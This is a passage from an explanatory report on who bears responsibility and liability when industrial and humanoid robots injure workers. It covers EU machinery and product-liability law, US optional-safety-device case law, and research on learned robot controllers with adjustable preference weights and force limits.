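Manufacturers' associations, including Germany's VDMA, had pressed for machinery to move to Section B. They argued that two overlapping laws would make companies do the same work twice. The European Union accepted that the laws might overlap, and EUROGIP expects manufacturers will no longer need separate assessments for an AI safety component and the complete machine. That seems a real saving, especially for small firms, and it needn't weaken protection if the delegated acts carry over the full requirements. EUROGIP cautions that the result will depend on what those acts contain.

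The European Trade Union Confederation opposed the omnibus as deregulation. The requirements for manufacturers are due to return by 2028, but some of the employer's duties are not. One is the AI Act's requirement that employers tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. The move to Section B removes that duty for systems that are high-risk only as part of a machine, and the list of rules the Commission must carry over doesn't include it. Unless national law requires consultation, an employer could install the arm with the camera-based network without first telling the person at the bench that a neural network controls when the arm slows down.

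Industry also has a stronger position than trade unions in drafting the guide. Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, and the European garden machinery federation each lead one of the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's five subgroups, while no trade union leads any. Experts from the Netherlands, Italy and France lead the other three, including the Italian-led group on AI safety functions.

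## Who pays after an injury when the safer option was left to the buyer

The Machinery Regulation determines who has the manufacturer's duties for a robot, but who compensates a worker injured by the robot depends on liability law. American courts have dealt with a similar question for decades in cases about presses, buses and loaders. Typically, a manufacturer sells a machine without a safety device that it offers as an option or expects the buyer to fit. The buyer does without it, and the machine injures someone who had no say in the purchase.

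The injured person usually claims that the design was defective. In New York, this claim doesn't require proof that the manufacturer was careless. A jury weighs the product's risks against its usefulness and cost, using seven factors, including the likelihood of injury, the availability of a safer design and the injured person's ability to avoid harm by taking care. Courts disagree about how to treat this claim when the buyer knew about the safer design and turned it down.

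### The bus company that declined an alarm

In September 1988, a colleague reversing a school bus hit Concetta Scarangella, a driver for Huntington Coach, in the company's parking yard. According to the New York Court of Appeals' *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (1999), the manufacturer had offered an alarm that sounded whenever a driver selected reverse. Huntington's president, Kevin Clifford, knew about the alarm but declined it because "it screams". The yard held about 100 buses and was in a residential area. The company already had trouble with neighbours over noise, so Clifford told drivers to be careful and sound the horn instead.

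The court upheld a ruling that kept the alarm claim from the jury. Under its test, a product without an optional safety device is not defective if three conditions hold. The buyer must know the product and its use thoroughly, and actually know that the device is available. The product must not be unreasonably dangerous without the device in some normal circumstances of use. The buyer must also be able to weigh the benefits and risks of going without the device for the buyer's intended use. The court reasoned that such a buyer can judge the risk better than the manufacturer, so a "well-considered decision" to do without the device excuses the manufacturer.

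The test concerns the decision to buy, not what happens afterwards. DiFiore, then the court's chief judge, acknowledged in *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc* (2019) that there was no evidence the driver had sounded the horn, and that Scarangella hadn't heard one. The manufacturer still benefited from the exception, even though Clifford's substitute for the alarm had failed.

The second condition is also easier to meet than it sounds. In *Passante v. Agway* (2009), the same court said it is enough that some buyers can use the product normally without the device and run no unreasonable risk. Each buyer then judges whether they are one of those buyers. The requirement that the buyer know about the device is stricter. In a 2021 appeal, New York courts found a factual dispute over a truck without a reversing alarm because the employer who had bought it testified that he "didn't know" the alarm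 was available. The employer in *Cordani v Thompson & Johnson Equip. Co., Inc*, also a New York case, had tested several makes of forklift before leasing seven, which is much closer to the informed buyer the test requires.

### Why New Jersey would not rely on the employer

New Jersey's highest court had already taken a different view in the case of John Bexiga, an 18-year-old high-school student who worked nights at a factory. One evening in 1966, a foreman moved him to a punch press he had never used. He placed metal discs under the ram by hand and pressed a foot pedal, and finished about 270 in 40 minutes. When one disc landed crooked, he reached in to straighten it just as his foot pressed the pedal, and the ram crushed his hand.

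In *Bexiga v. Havir Mfg. Corp*, decided by the New Jersey Supreme Court in 1972, mechanical engineer Andrew Gass testified that a control with two widely spaced buttons would have suited every normal use of the press. Such a control would have kept both of Bexiga's hands away from the ram. Gass conceded that manufacturers customarily left buyers to provide safety devices for such presses, but said buyers "almost never" did.

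A lower court upheld the dismissal of Bexiga's claim against the manufacturer of a press because the manufacturer could expect the employer to add suitable guards, especially since state law required factory owners to do so. The supreme court reversed that decision. Casebriefs' *Bexiga v. Havir Mfg. Corp* quotes the court's refusal to leave safety devices to the "haphazard conduct of the ultimate purchaser". The court held that the law had to place the duty on the manufacturer, wherever feasible, to be certain that every machine had a safety device. Bexiga still had to persuade a jury that the press was defective, but the manufacturer could no longer defeat the claim by arguing that guards were the employer's responsibility.

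Six years later, the court considered a case closer to that of a changed robot setting, because somebody had altered the machine at the employer's factory. In *Cepeda v. Cumberland Engineering Company, Inc.* (Conford, 1978), Jose Cepeda lost four fingers in a machine that cut strands of plastic into pellets. The manufacturer had supplied a bolted guard, but somebody had taken it off before Cepeda's night shift. Staff had to remove the guard for cleaning when the colour of the plastic changed drastically, sometimes four times in a shift. An engineer testified that an interlock costing $25 or $30 would have stopped the machine from running without its guard.

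An intermediate court had ruled for the manufacturer because it was "entitled to expect normal use". The supreme court disagreed, reasoning that if workers had to remove the guard often, a jury could find it foreseeable that someone would eventually run the machine without it. The jury could then ask whether a prudent manufacturer would have sold the machine without an interlock. The court ordered a new trial only on whether Cepeda's own conduct should defeat the claim, because the first jury had given inconsistent answers. On a robot, the equivalent of the interlock would be a control that blocks the fast setting until the arm detects a working scanner. If that control is cheap, a manufacturer that leaves it out may be liable even if the manual includes a warning.

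Other states are split. FBT Gibbons' *When Buyers Choose and Manufacturers Pay* (2026), a law firm's overview, groups Minnesota and Alabama with New Jersey. Iowa, Missouri and Indiana have followed New York, though Iowa does so only when the machine has several uses and the safety device would impair some of them. Many other states weigh the risks and benefits case by case. The firm writes for lawyers who defend manufacturers and urges them to argue for New York's approach, so its description of New Jersey's rule as outdated is partly advocacy.

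Integrators may have a further defence if they build what the employer ordered. *Danger Is My Business* (Ausness, 2014) describes *Moon v. Winger Boss*, in which moving machinery caught a worker's arm in an exposed sprocket and chain. The employer's specifications had not included guards. The Nebraska court held that a manufacturer who follows the buyer's specifications isn't liable unless those specifications are "obviously, patently, or glaringly dangerous". An order for a 1.0-metre-per-second arm with no scanner might qualify as a design specification, but an order for a cell that makes 500 parts an hour probably wouldn't, because it leaves the integrator to choose the speed and the guarding.

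### A loader rented for two days

In *Fasolas*, a rental company called Taylor had bought the machine, and the person who died was its customer. Elias Fasolas rented a small Bobcat loader, a ride-on machine for moving soil, to clear land on his family's property. A tree about nine feet tall, still rooted, slid past the bucket into the open cab and crushed him. Bobcat sold an optional kit with a thick plastic door for $800 to $1,000, around 4% of the loader's price of about $22,000. Taylor had not bought the kit.

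A jury awarded $1 million, assigning half the fault to Taylor and a quarter each to the manufacturer and its distributor. The first appeal court agreed that the *Scarangella* exception couldn't apply to a sale to a rental company, because Taylor had no control over its customers and the person who chose the loaders "was not at risk of personal harm". The Court of Appeals reversed, six to one, and ordered a new trial of the claim against the manufacturer and distributor. DiFiore held that the exception doesn't require the buyer to be at risk. People often buy products for others to use, and Clifford hadn't worked in the bus yard either. A rental company can also limit the danger by asking customers what they plan to do and refusing unsuitable jobs.

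Judge Jenny Rivera, dissenting from DiFiore's opinion, argued that only the renter knew what the loader would be doing, so only an informed renter could weigh the risk. Both Taylor employees who testified had apparently learned about the door only after the accident, and Bobcat's 20-item delivery checklist didn't mention it by name. Rivera's argument seems stronger for weekend customers like Fasolas than for the fire departments and contractors who rented the same machines. But the majority decided only that manufacturers may try to prove that a rental company made an informed choice, not that Taylor had made one.

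### Which reasons survive when the worker did not choose

Letting buyers choose is easiest to justify when they risk only their own safety. In *Rainbow v. Albert Elia Building Co.* (1981), another New York case, an experienced motorcycle racer was hurt in a crash on a motorcycle without the optional crash bars. He had removed such bars from an earlier motorcycle, so he knew what he was giving up.

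Ausness lists the reasons that courts and scholars give for leaving safety options to the buyer. People should be free to take risks and to spend their money on other things. Some people can bear risks better because they are skilled or well insured. The buyer of a multi-purpose machine also knows best which devices the job requires. Not all of these reasons apply when the buyer is an employer. The worker didn't make the choice, and the employer keeps the savings. Even if the employer is well insured, the worker is no less likely to be injured.

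The employer's knowledge of the job is still a good reason to let the employer choose between settings, because a manufacturer can't know whether the rack has a gap where the arm could trap someone's hand. But knowing about a danger doesn't give the employer enough reason to avoid it. DiFiore wrote that Clifford had "undoubtedly" considered the employees' safety, which is plausible given the instruction to sound the horn. Even so, Clifford was weighing complaints from neighbours, which he had to deal with, against an injury that somebody else would suffer.

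New Jersey's rule depends less on who bought the machine. It assumes that many buyers won't fit guards and that the manufacturer can provide one device that suits all normal uses. Both assumptions can hold when the injured person is an employee. The second assumption is a problem for robots, because the right speed varies so much between jobs. A cap of 0.5 metres per second on every arm would protect a person at the bench, but would cut output at a bench where nobody reaches in. The rule works better for a control that slows the arm only when someone is close.

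### What workers' compensation leaves out

American employers usually pay for workplace injuries through workers' compensation, which covers medical treatment and part of the worker's lost wages regardless of who was at fault. In return, the worker normally can't sue the employer. Injured workers get money without years of litigation, but generally nothing for pain or for a hobby they can no longer enjoy.

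The limit on what the employer pays affects the choice of speed. As an invented example, suppose an injury causes losses of $200,000, of which workers' compensation covers $80,000. Running the arm faster causes one more such injury every 20 years, an average loss of $10,000 a year, and earns the employer an extra $7,000 a year. The faster setting therefore costs $3,000 a year more than it earns when everyone's losses are counted. But the employer's share of the injury costs averages only $4,000 a year, so the employer gains $3,000. If its insurance premium rises by only half of what the insurer pays out, it gains $5,000. A real employer also loses working days and may face fines, but its costs can still be lower than the total losses.

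The worker can recover the remaining $120,000 by suing the manufacturer. If New York's exception applies, that claim fails too, and the worker bears the loss. The exception suits Taylor better than Clifford's company. DiFiore noted that Taylor was liable for Fasolas's death and so had a financial interest in its customers' safety, while workers' compensation shielded the bus company from direct liability. Yet the court had created the exception for the bus company, which had less to lose. Rivera left open whether the exception should cover employers at all, because no party had raised the question.

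The employer's protection has gaps. In *Scarangella*, the manufacturer had brought Huntington into the case as a third party. Since 1996, New York has allowed such claims only for the most serious injuries, or where the employer agreed in writing to bear the cost. New Jersey also lets a worker sue an employer whose conduct was substantially certain to cause injury. LexisNexis' *Modification of Safety Guard May Subject NJ Employer to Tort Liability* (2020) reports a case that could meet this test, in which an employee alleged that the company had replaced a guard with a piece of tape so that a machine could run continuously. Moving a supplied slider within its range is much less extreme conduct.

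### The European Union's new liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Anyone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. Robots sold earlier stay under the old rules, even if they injure someone years later. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new rules into national law. If a country misses the deadline, an injured worker may have to claim against a private company under the old law until parliament acts.

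A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the instructions, reasonably foreseeable use and whether the product can keep learning after it is sold. A manufacturer can't escape liability merely by showing that the robot met an ISO standard. It has a defence if legal requirements caused the defect, but that defence doesn't cover ISO standards because they are voluntary. An injured worker can't prove a defect merely by showing that a better robot is available.

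Software now counts as a product in its own right under EU law. DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* notes that the directive's preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. If a robot maker installs another company's neural network and the network makes the robot defective, an injured worker can claim full compensation from either company.

Manufacturers also remain responsible for longer. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software, or a missing safety update, still under its control, and being able to send updates counts as control. Suppose customer reports show that the arm's elbow swings too wide at the "faster" setting. A manufacturer that could fix this with an update but doesn't may be liable for the next injury, even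 if the robot seemed safe when it left the factory.

Responsibility can move to someone who makes a substantial modification outside the manufacturer's control and then sells the product or puts it into service. It's less clear whether this applies when an employer modifies a robot it already uses, because the European Union defines putting into service as a product's first use. An employer that raises a robot's speed limit beyond the assessed range could therefore have the manufacturer's duties under the Machinery Regulation while a court still has to decide whether it counts as a manufacturer for compensation.

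Proof is often the hardest part of such a claim, since few workers can inspect a neural network. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the worker may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions.

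These rules may let workers get the logs that the Machinery Regulation requires but doesn't entitle them to see. However, a court can only order a defendant to hand over evidence that the defendant has at its disposal. If the slider's history is on the employer's server and the manufacturer has no access to it, the worker has to rely on national rules to get it. The worker also has to sue within three years of learning about the injury, the defect and who is liable, and usually within ten years of the product's sale, though some robots stay in service longer than that.

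### One injury under three sets of rules

Suppose a supervisor with a late order moves the slider on the previous section's hypothetical arm from "gentler" (0.5 metres per second) to "faster" (1.0), still within the range the manufacturer assessed. A worker then reaches into the rack 20 centimetres ahead of the arm, and a sensor triggers a stop. The arm would have stopped after 10 centimetres at the gentler setting, but it needs 30 at the faster one, so it is still moving at about 0.7 metres per second when it crushes the worker's hand against the rack.

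In New York, the worker receives workers' compensation and sues the manufacturer. The manufacturer argues that the employer knew about the slider, that many benches can safely use the faster setting, and that only the employer could see the gap in the rack. This argument is good if a plant manager chose the setting after studying the bench, but weaker if a supervisor moved the slider at the end of a long shift, because the exception requires a well-considered decision. A court might also refuse to apply the exception. Under Rivera's reading, it covers only optional safety devices, whereas the gentler setting came with the arm. The jury would then weigh the arm's risks and benefits as usual, and the manufacturer could still argue that supplying a gentler setting made the design reasonable.

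In New Jersey, the employer's choice wouldn't excuse the manufacturer. The question would be whether the manufacturer should have foreseen that a busy employer would select "faster" at a bench like this one. If so, the jury could consider whether a practical device, such as an automatic slowdown near the rack, would have prevented the injury without making the arm useless. The worker could still lose if no such device existed or if the device would have stopped the arm all day.

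Under the new European rules, selecting "faster" is a foreseeable use of the arm, since the manufacturer provided the setting. The worker still has to show that the arm was defective, though legal presumptions can help in some cases. If "faster" is reasonably safe with a scanner, and the employer ignored a clear instruction to install one, the manufacturer has a serious defence. But if the arm was defective, the compensation the manufacturer owes the worker can be reduced only for the worker's own fault, not the employer's.

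The table shows who bears a loss of 200,000 dollars or euros, using the earlier figures and leaving out legal costs. It covers the case where accident insurance replaces the employer's liability, as it largely does in Germany, and the court awards compensation for the whole loss.

| Result | Manufacturer | Employer's accident insurer | Worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, exception applies | 0 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
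| New Jersey, arm defective | 200,000 | 0 | 0 |
| European Union, arm defective | 200,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Any of the three, arm not defective | 0 | 80,000 | 120,000 |

The insurer ends up paying nothing in the second and third rows because it can usually recover its 80,000 from the manufacturer's payment. In the United States, it typically has a claim on whatever the worker wins. In the European Union, an insurer that has taken over the worker's rights can sue the manufacturer directly. The party that moved the slider may therefore pay least when the worker receives full compensation.

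New Jersey's rule and the European one mainly give the manufacturer a reason to make the arm safer, by blocking "faster" near a rack or lowering the top speed for everyone. They do much less to make the employer careful. A manufacturer can try to correct this in the sales contract. European law forbids terms that limit what the manufacturer owes the injured worker, but leaves it to national law whether the manufacturer can recover the money from the employer. Where national law allows this, the contract could require the employer to reimburse the manufacturer for injuries that happen when the employer has chosen "faster" in a cell without a scanner.

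## Learned humanoid controllers with an adjustable preference

The arm with the "gentler" and "faster" slider was hypothetical, but researchers have run learned controllers with a similar setting on real humanoid robots. The setting is one of the numbers fed into a neural network, and changing it can change how the robot stands, steps and reacts to a push. Someone reading a label such as "energy" could not tell that the setting also affects how often the robot falls.

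### How one network learns many operating points

These controllers are trained with reinforcement learning. A simulated robot tries movements, a formula scores the result with a number called the reward, and the training software adjusts the controller's neural network so that movements with high rewards become more likely. Engineers usually want several things at once, such as getting up, saving energy and staying upright after a push, so they add several rewards together with fixed weights. Whoever picks the weights sets the balance between these goals, and changing it requires retraining the network.

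A preference-conditioned policy is trained on a list of rewards (a vector), with one number for each objective. For each practice run, the software draws a random set of weights, feeds them into the network along with the sensor readings, and uses the same weights to combine the rewards. Over many runs, the network learns which movements score well under which weights. After training, someone can change the network's behaviour by entering new weights.

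Li and colleagues built a controller of this kind, called PCHC, for the Unitree G1 humanoid. It has two adjustable objectives with weights *λ*₁ and *λ*₂, which add up to 1. For each movement, the software estimates an advantage, which is how much better things went than expected. It then combines the advantages:

*A* = *λ*₁*A*₁ + *λ*₂*A*₂ + *A*₀

*A*₁ and *A*₂ are the advantages for the two objectives, and *A*₀ is the advantage for the basic task. In an invented example, a relaxed way of standing has an advantage of +1 for energy, −2 for resisting pushes and +0.2 for the task. With weights of 0.75 on energy and 0.25 on resisting pushes, the total is +0.45, so training makes this way of standing more likely. With even weights, the total is −0.3, so training makes it less likely. Because the network receives the weights as an input, it can learn to stand this way in the first case but not in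 the second.

The task reward always keeps its full weight, so a person cannot set the robot to stay on the floor. Some rewards for basic stability also have fixed weights. The designers therefore decided which goals a person could trade away, including resistance to pushes.

To estimate an advantage, the software uses a second kind of network, called a critic, to predict how well things should go. PCHC has one critic for the task and one for each objective. A single critic would have to predict a total that changes with every new set of weights.

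PCHC produces movements by blending the outputs of five smaller networks, called experts, spaced evenly along a line from one objective to the other. A fixed formula sets each expert's share using the Beta distribution, a bell-like curve whose peak moves with the preference weights. With invented values for the curve's shape, the middle expert would supply 47% of the output at an even preference, and each of its neighbours 26%. With full weight on one objective, the expert at that end would supply 72%. Li and colleagues compared the fixed formula with a version that learned its own blend. The formula improved hypervolume, a measure of the quality and range of the available trade-offs, by about 2.5% for getting up and from 0.14 to 0.20 for walking.

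However, weighted sums can miss good compromises. Suppose a network could learn three ways of walking. One scores 1 for speed and 0 for stability, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.45 for both. The third is on the Pareto front because neither of the others beats it on both counts. With equal weights, it totals 0.45 and each extreme totals 0.5. With any other weights, one of the extremes totals more than 0.5, while the compromise stays at 0.45. Training would never favour the compromise, and a slider built on this network would jump from one extreme to the other.

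*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a central limitation of weighted sums, which can find only the convex parts of the front, those without such dents. According to *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024), the dents disappear if the robot can choose from every stationary policy (a fixed rule for turning situations into movements). A real network can represent only some of these policies, so engineers have to test whether its slider misses any part of the front.

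### Saving energy at the price of falls

Li and colleagues' first test was fall recovery. The robot starts face down, gets up and then has to stay standing while the simulation pushes it. They ran 1,000 simulated robots at each of five settings.

| Weight on saving energy | Weight on resisting pushes | Average energy (J) | Displacement after a mild push (m) | Still standing after strong pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
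| 1.00 | 0.00 | 463 | 1.82 | 62.2% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 481 | 1.73 | 68.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 518 | 1.62 | 75.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 583 | 1.12 | 92.0% |
| 0.00 | 1.00 | 666 | 0.75 | 96.6% |

From the first row to the last, energy use rises by 44% and the share of robots that fall drops from 38% to 3%. Most of the extra energy appears to go into standing firmly, because the energy used to get up rises by about 6%, while the energy used afterwards rises by about 55%.

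Equal increases in the weight raise the success rate by unequal amounts. The first quarter moved from energy to resistance adds about 6 percentage points, the second 8, the third 16 and the last 5. A weight of 0.25 therefore gives an employer only a sixth of the available protection, while 0.75 gives 87%. The last quarter also takes 18 joules for each percentage point gained, compared with 3 to 5 joules for the others.

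Li and colleagues compared PCHC with a single-setting method adapted from an earlier controller, HoST, which used 550 joules and kept 69.2% of robots standing. They say that several PCHC settings dominate it, but in their table only the even split both uses less energy and keeps more robots standing. The real G1 behaved much like the simulated one. With full weight on energy, it got up with little effort but quickly lost its balance when pushed, while with full weight on resistance it withstood the same pushes.

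In the walking test, the choice was between long strides and resisting pushes.

| Weight on stride length | Weight on resisting pushes | Average stride (m) | Average deviation from the path (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Here the first quarter of the weight moved from stride to resistance matters most, reducing the deviation by 34 centimetres and shortening the stride by 7. The last two quarters together reduce the deviation by only 10 centimetres and shorten the stride by 25. With full weight on stride, the robot strays far enough on average to bump into someone standing half a metre from its path.

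The paper lists the weights for the two tasks in opposite orders. For getting up, (1, 0) puts full weight on saving energy, which makes the robot most likely to fall. For walking, (1, 0) puts full weight on resisting pushes, which makes it steadiest. One row of the walking results reads (0.10, 0.00), evidently a misprint for (1.00, 0.00), since the weights must add up to 1. A reader can work out the order from the text, but a technician entering two numbers on a screen might not notice that it had changed.

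Li and colleagues also switched a simulated robot from one extreme to the other mid-task, and it carried on without losing its balance. A smooth switch is useful, but it may also give people nearby no obvious sign that the robot has become easier to knock over.

### Obeying a command or yielding to a push

A humanoid that walks among people will sometimes get a command to go one way while a person pushes it another way. Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance*, trained a controller with an adjustable balance between the two. To compare a push with a command, they convert the push into a speed:

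*r*_c = exp(−|*v* − *v*_c|²/*σ*)

*r*_f = exp(−|*v* − *kF*|²/*σ*)

The first reward is highest when the robot's velocity *v* matches the commanded velocity *v*_c. The second is highest when *v* matches *kF*, the push *F* multiplied by a constant *k*. *σ* sets how quickly both rewards fall as *v* moves away from these values. If *k* were 0.02 metres per second for each newton, a backward push of 30 newtons would make the second reward highest when the robot walked backwards at 0.6 metres per second, even if the command was to walk forwards at 1.0.

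The two weights add up to 2, and the software draws a new pair for each practice run. The robot has no touch sensors, so part of the network learns to infer pushes from recent joint movements. In simulation, Leng and colleagues tried 21 weightings against backward pushes of 10, 20 and 30 newtons and found a fairly smooth transition from obeying commands to yielding to the push. When the push came from the side, the robot combined both responses and walked diagonally.

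They also changed the weight every 4 seconds during a 12-second walk, and the simulated robot adjusted without stumbling. In those runs the robot had either a command to follow or a push to yield to, but not both, so the test doesn't show what happens if someone changes the weight while the two conflict.

In a harder 20-second test, they pushed the simulated robot in a random direction for one second every 5 seconds. The table gives the share of 20 trials in which the robot stayed upright. The comparison controller had similar training but no reward for yielding.

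| Controller | 30 N | 40 N | 50 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison controller | 100% | 45% | 0% |
| Full weight on commands | 100% | 90% | 35% |
| Even weights | 100% | 85% | 50% |
| Full weight on yielding | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The training seems to matter more here than the weight on yielding. Even with that weight set to zero, the adjustable controller kept the robot up in 18 of 20 trials at 40 newtons, while the comparison controller did so in 9. At 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5-kilogram object, the difference between 35% and 50% is only three trials, which could easily be chance. No setting kept the robot up in more than half the trials at that force.

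A person could lead around a real Booster T1, an adult-sized humanoid, with a pull of about 10 newtons when the setting fully favoured yielding. With the comparison controller, it took over 25 newtons, and often more than the gauge's limit of 30. With the setting evenly balanced, the robot also stayed standing when hanging balls of up to 5 kilograms swung into it.

Yielding isn't always safe, though. A worker pinned between the robot and a wall needs it to give way, but if someone leans on the robot by accident, giving way could send it into a colleague on the other side. The best setting depends on who is pushing and who else is nearby, and the controller has no information about either.

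### Why a weight is not a risk level

A weight multiplies a score, so its effect depends on the size of the other scores, and a weight of 0.5 does not correspond to half the risk or to any particular level of risk. If an engineer switched the energy score from joules to kilojoules, the score would shrink a thousandfold, and the same weight would produce a robot that hardly saved energy. *Multi-objective Model-based Policy Search for Data-efficient Learning with Sparse Rewards* (2018) warns that weights therefore need a good method of normalisation, or bringing the scores to a common scale. PCHC normalises its scores, but the meaning of 0.5 then depends on how much each score varied during training.

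The scores are also proxies for what people care about. PCHC's reward for resisting pushes penalises how far and how fast the robot moves after a push. A robot that moves less usually stays on its feet, but the preference weight doesn't represent a probability of falling.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, tested whether changing a weight does what a person would expect. Their simulated G1 had adjustable weights for five objectives: energy, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. They raised each weight in steps from 0.05 to 0.95 and measured how much the scores for that objective and the other four changed.

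The results depended on where in the training the software combined the objectives. When it added up the rewards at the start, as Leng and colleagues do, a weight changed its own score 1.6 times as much as it changed the others on average. When it combined the advantages, as PCHC does, the ratio was 2.2, but the weight had only half as much effect on its own score. Some of the effect on other scores is unavoidable, because the weights add up to 1, so raising one lowers the rest. Someone who adjusts the arm swing will also change how the robot places its feet.

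In 15% to 21% of the comparisons, depending on the training method, raising an objective's weight did not raise its score. The robot also fell in 7% to 8% of runs. In a second simulation system, with a fixed walking direction, raising a weight failed to raise the score in 6% to 8% of comparisons, and the robot fell in fewer than 1% of runs. The reliability of the same five labels can therefore vary considerably with the task and the software.

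An employer might turn up "energy" to get a longer shift out of each battery. In Li and colleagues' simulation, moving the control from the resistance end to the energy-saving end makes the robot about 11 times as likely to fall after a strong push. The label describes the benefit to the employer but not the possible harm to someone beside the robot. On the reading of the European rule given earlier, the manufacturer would have to assess every position of such a control, whatever its label.

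A safer design would let the employer choose a measured result. The screen could offer "stays standing in at least 90% of push tests", and the software would look up the matching weight, which is 0.75 on resistance in the fall-recovery table. That weight applies only to the robot, floor and pushes tested, so the manufacturer would have to repeat the tests for a robot that carries boxes or walks on a wet floor.

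### Inputs that state a limit

Other learned controllers take a limit as input. A limit usually has a unit, such as newtons, so people can compare it with a standard or check it with a gauge. But training a network to stay within a limit doesn't guarantee that it will, and some networks do so more reliably than others.

An early example is the constraint-conditioned policy that Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained for simple simulated robots. A robot collected cost whenever it crossed a boundary or, in some tasks, went too fast. The person enters a threshold *ε*, and the policy aims for

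the highest expected reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ *ε*

The team trained the software with thresholds of 20, 40 and 60, then tested it with thresholds from 10 to 70. On average, the robots exceeded the threshold by 0.2 to 3.1, depending on the task, while some simpler methods exceeded it by more than 20.

Limiting the expected cost protects people considerably less than limiting the cost of each run. If nine runs have a cost of 0 and the tenth has a cost of 200, the average is 20, so a policy with a limit of 20 has met it, even though the other nine runs don't help the person who was in the way on the tenth. Yao and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how far the policy can exceed its limit, but the proof assumes that the network's estimates have a particular mathematical form, and the bound also applies to the average.

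*GentleHumanoid* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that lets a G1 hug people or help them stand up. Someone can change its force limit between 5 and 15 newtons during use. The controller uses virtual springs to pull the robot's hands, elbows and shoulders towards their target positions. If a spring would pull with 30 newtons and the limit is 10, the software scales the pull down to a third.

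This cap applies to the virtual springs, and the network has to learn movements that keep real contact forces similar. Training penalises a contact force only when it exceeds the limit by more than 10 newtons, so at a setting of 10 newtons the penalty starts at 20 newtons. When the team set the real robot to 10 newtons and pushed its arm with a force gauge, the effective range was 5 to 15 newtons. They report occasional overshoots of 1 to 3 newtons in real-world tests. The two comparison controllers needed peak forces of 25 and 51 newtons.

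These errors are small compared with the pain limits in ISO/TS 15066, which allow 140 newtons for clamping a hand or the chest. Lu and colleagues calculate that even 15 newtons on a quarter of a square centimetre would stay below the pressure limits for the chest and back. But the limits apply to each contact point separately, so a hug that presses in several places can exert more force in total. The limits also don't cover the force of the whole robot falling on someone.

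When a danger is easier to show than to measure, *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a person supply a picture of what must not happen, such as sweets lying in the wrong part of a table. A separate network, called a safety filter, predicts whether the robot's next movement would lead to a scene like the one in the picture, and takes over if it would.

The team uses conformal calibration to set the threshold for how similar an image must be to count as "like the picture". They collect pairs of images that people would regard as the same failure, use the software to score each pair's similarity, and choose a threshold that catches nearly all of them. With 99 pairs and a permitted miss rate of 10%, the threshold has to catch 90 pairs. If new images resemble the calibration images, the method guarantees that the software will recognise at least 90% of matching failures. Whoever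 chooses the miss rate also helps set the balance between speed and caution, since a lower rate makes the filter intervene earlier.

The guarantee covers recognising a failure, but the filter also has to predict one and steer away in time. In a simulated driving test, Agrawal and colleagues allowed a miss rate of 0.5%. The car still entered the forbidden area in 7.6% of runs, all of which began where a perfect controller could have avoided it. A filter with access to the car's exact position failed in 1.2%. The method also works only with images similar to those used in training, so it may not recognise a danger that nobody anticipated.

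Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani (2026), in *CS-Pi*, start from a robot arm that has already learned its job and add a constraint afterwards, such as an obstacle it must not touch. The arm's network turns random noise into a short series of movements. If these would hit the obstacle, the software finds the nearest series that wouldn't, mixes in some fresh noise and runs the network again from there. The share of the corrected movements that it keeps is

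*n* = *k*/(*k* + *δ*)

where *δ* is the size of the correction and *k* is a constant. With *k* at 50, a correction of 5 keeps 91% and one of 50 keeps half. A large correction therefore leaves room for a different route, such as passing the obstacle on the other side.

In a simulated shelf task, this method picked and placed the object without a collision in 81.3% of runs, compared with 55.3% when the arm carried out the nearest safe movement. It collided in 3.3% of runs, compared with 80% for the unmodified network. With this method, a real arm moved an apple to a plate safely in 11 of 20 attempts, compared with 8 for the nearest safe movement and 2 for the unmodified network.

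Bhattacharya and colleagues have no proof that repeating the procedure will lead to a safe movement. After a fixed number of attempts, the software can fall back on the nearest safe movement, which may not complete the task. Even that movement is safe only with respect to the obstacles the software has been given. In the apple test, a camera located the obstacles once at the start of each run and the software treated the scene as fixed, so it would not have accounted for a worker who reached in later.

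### Capping any setting from outside

On a fixed arm, a separate safety function caps the speed even if the network responds wrongly to the weights it is given or exceeds its limit. A humanoid can have similar but limited protection. A separate function could block settings that favour energy saving whenever a scanner detects someone nearby, or cap the walking speed that the network receives as a command. But these measures restrict only the network's inputs. If the robot does something dangerous anyway, the last resort is a protective stop, which can itself be dangerous because the robot has to balance.

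*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* describes an experiment in which four Siemens engineers had a G1 move small cubes in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell. A light curtain guarded the open side. If someone broke the beam, a safety controller sent the robot a stop command by radio. The engineers could assess the equipment up to that point with established methods, and it was capable of PL e, the highest level of reliability.

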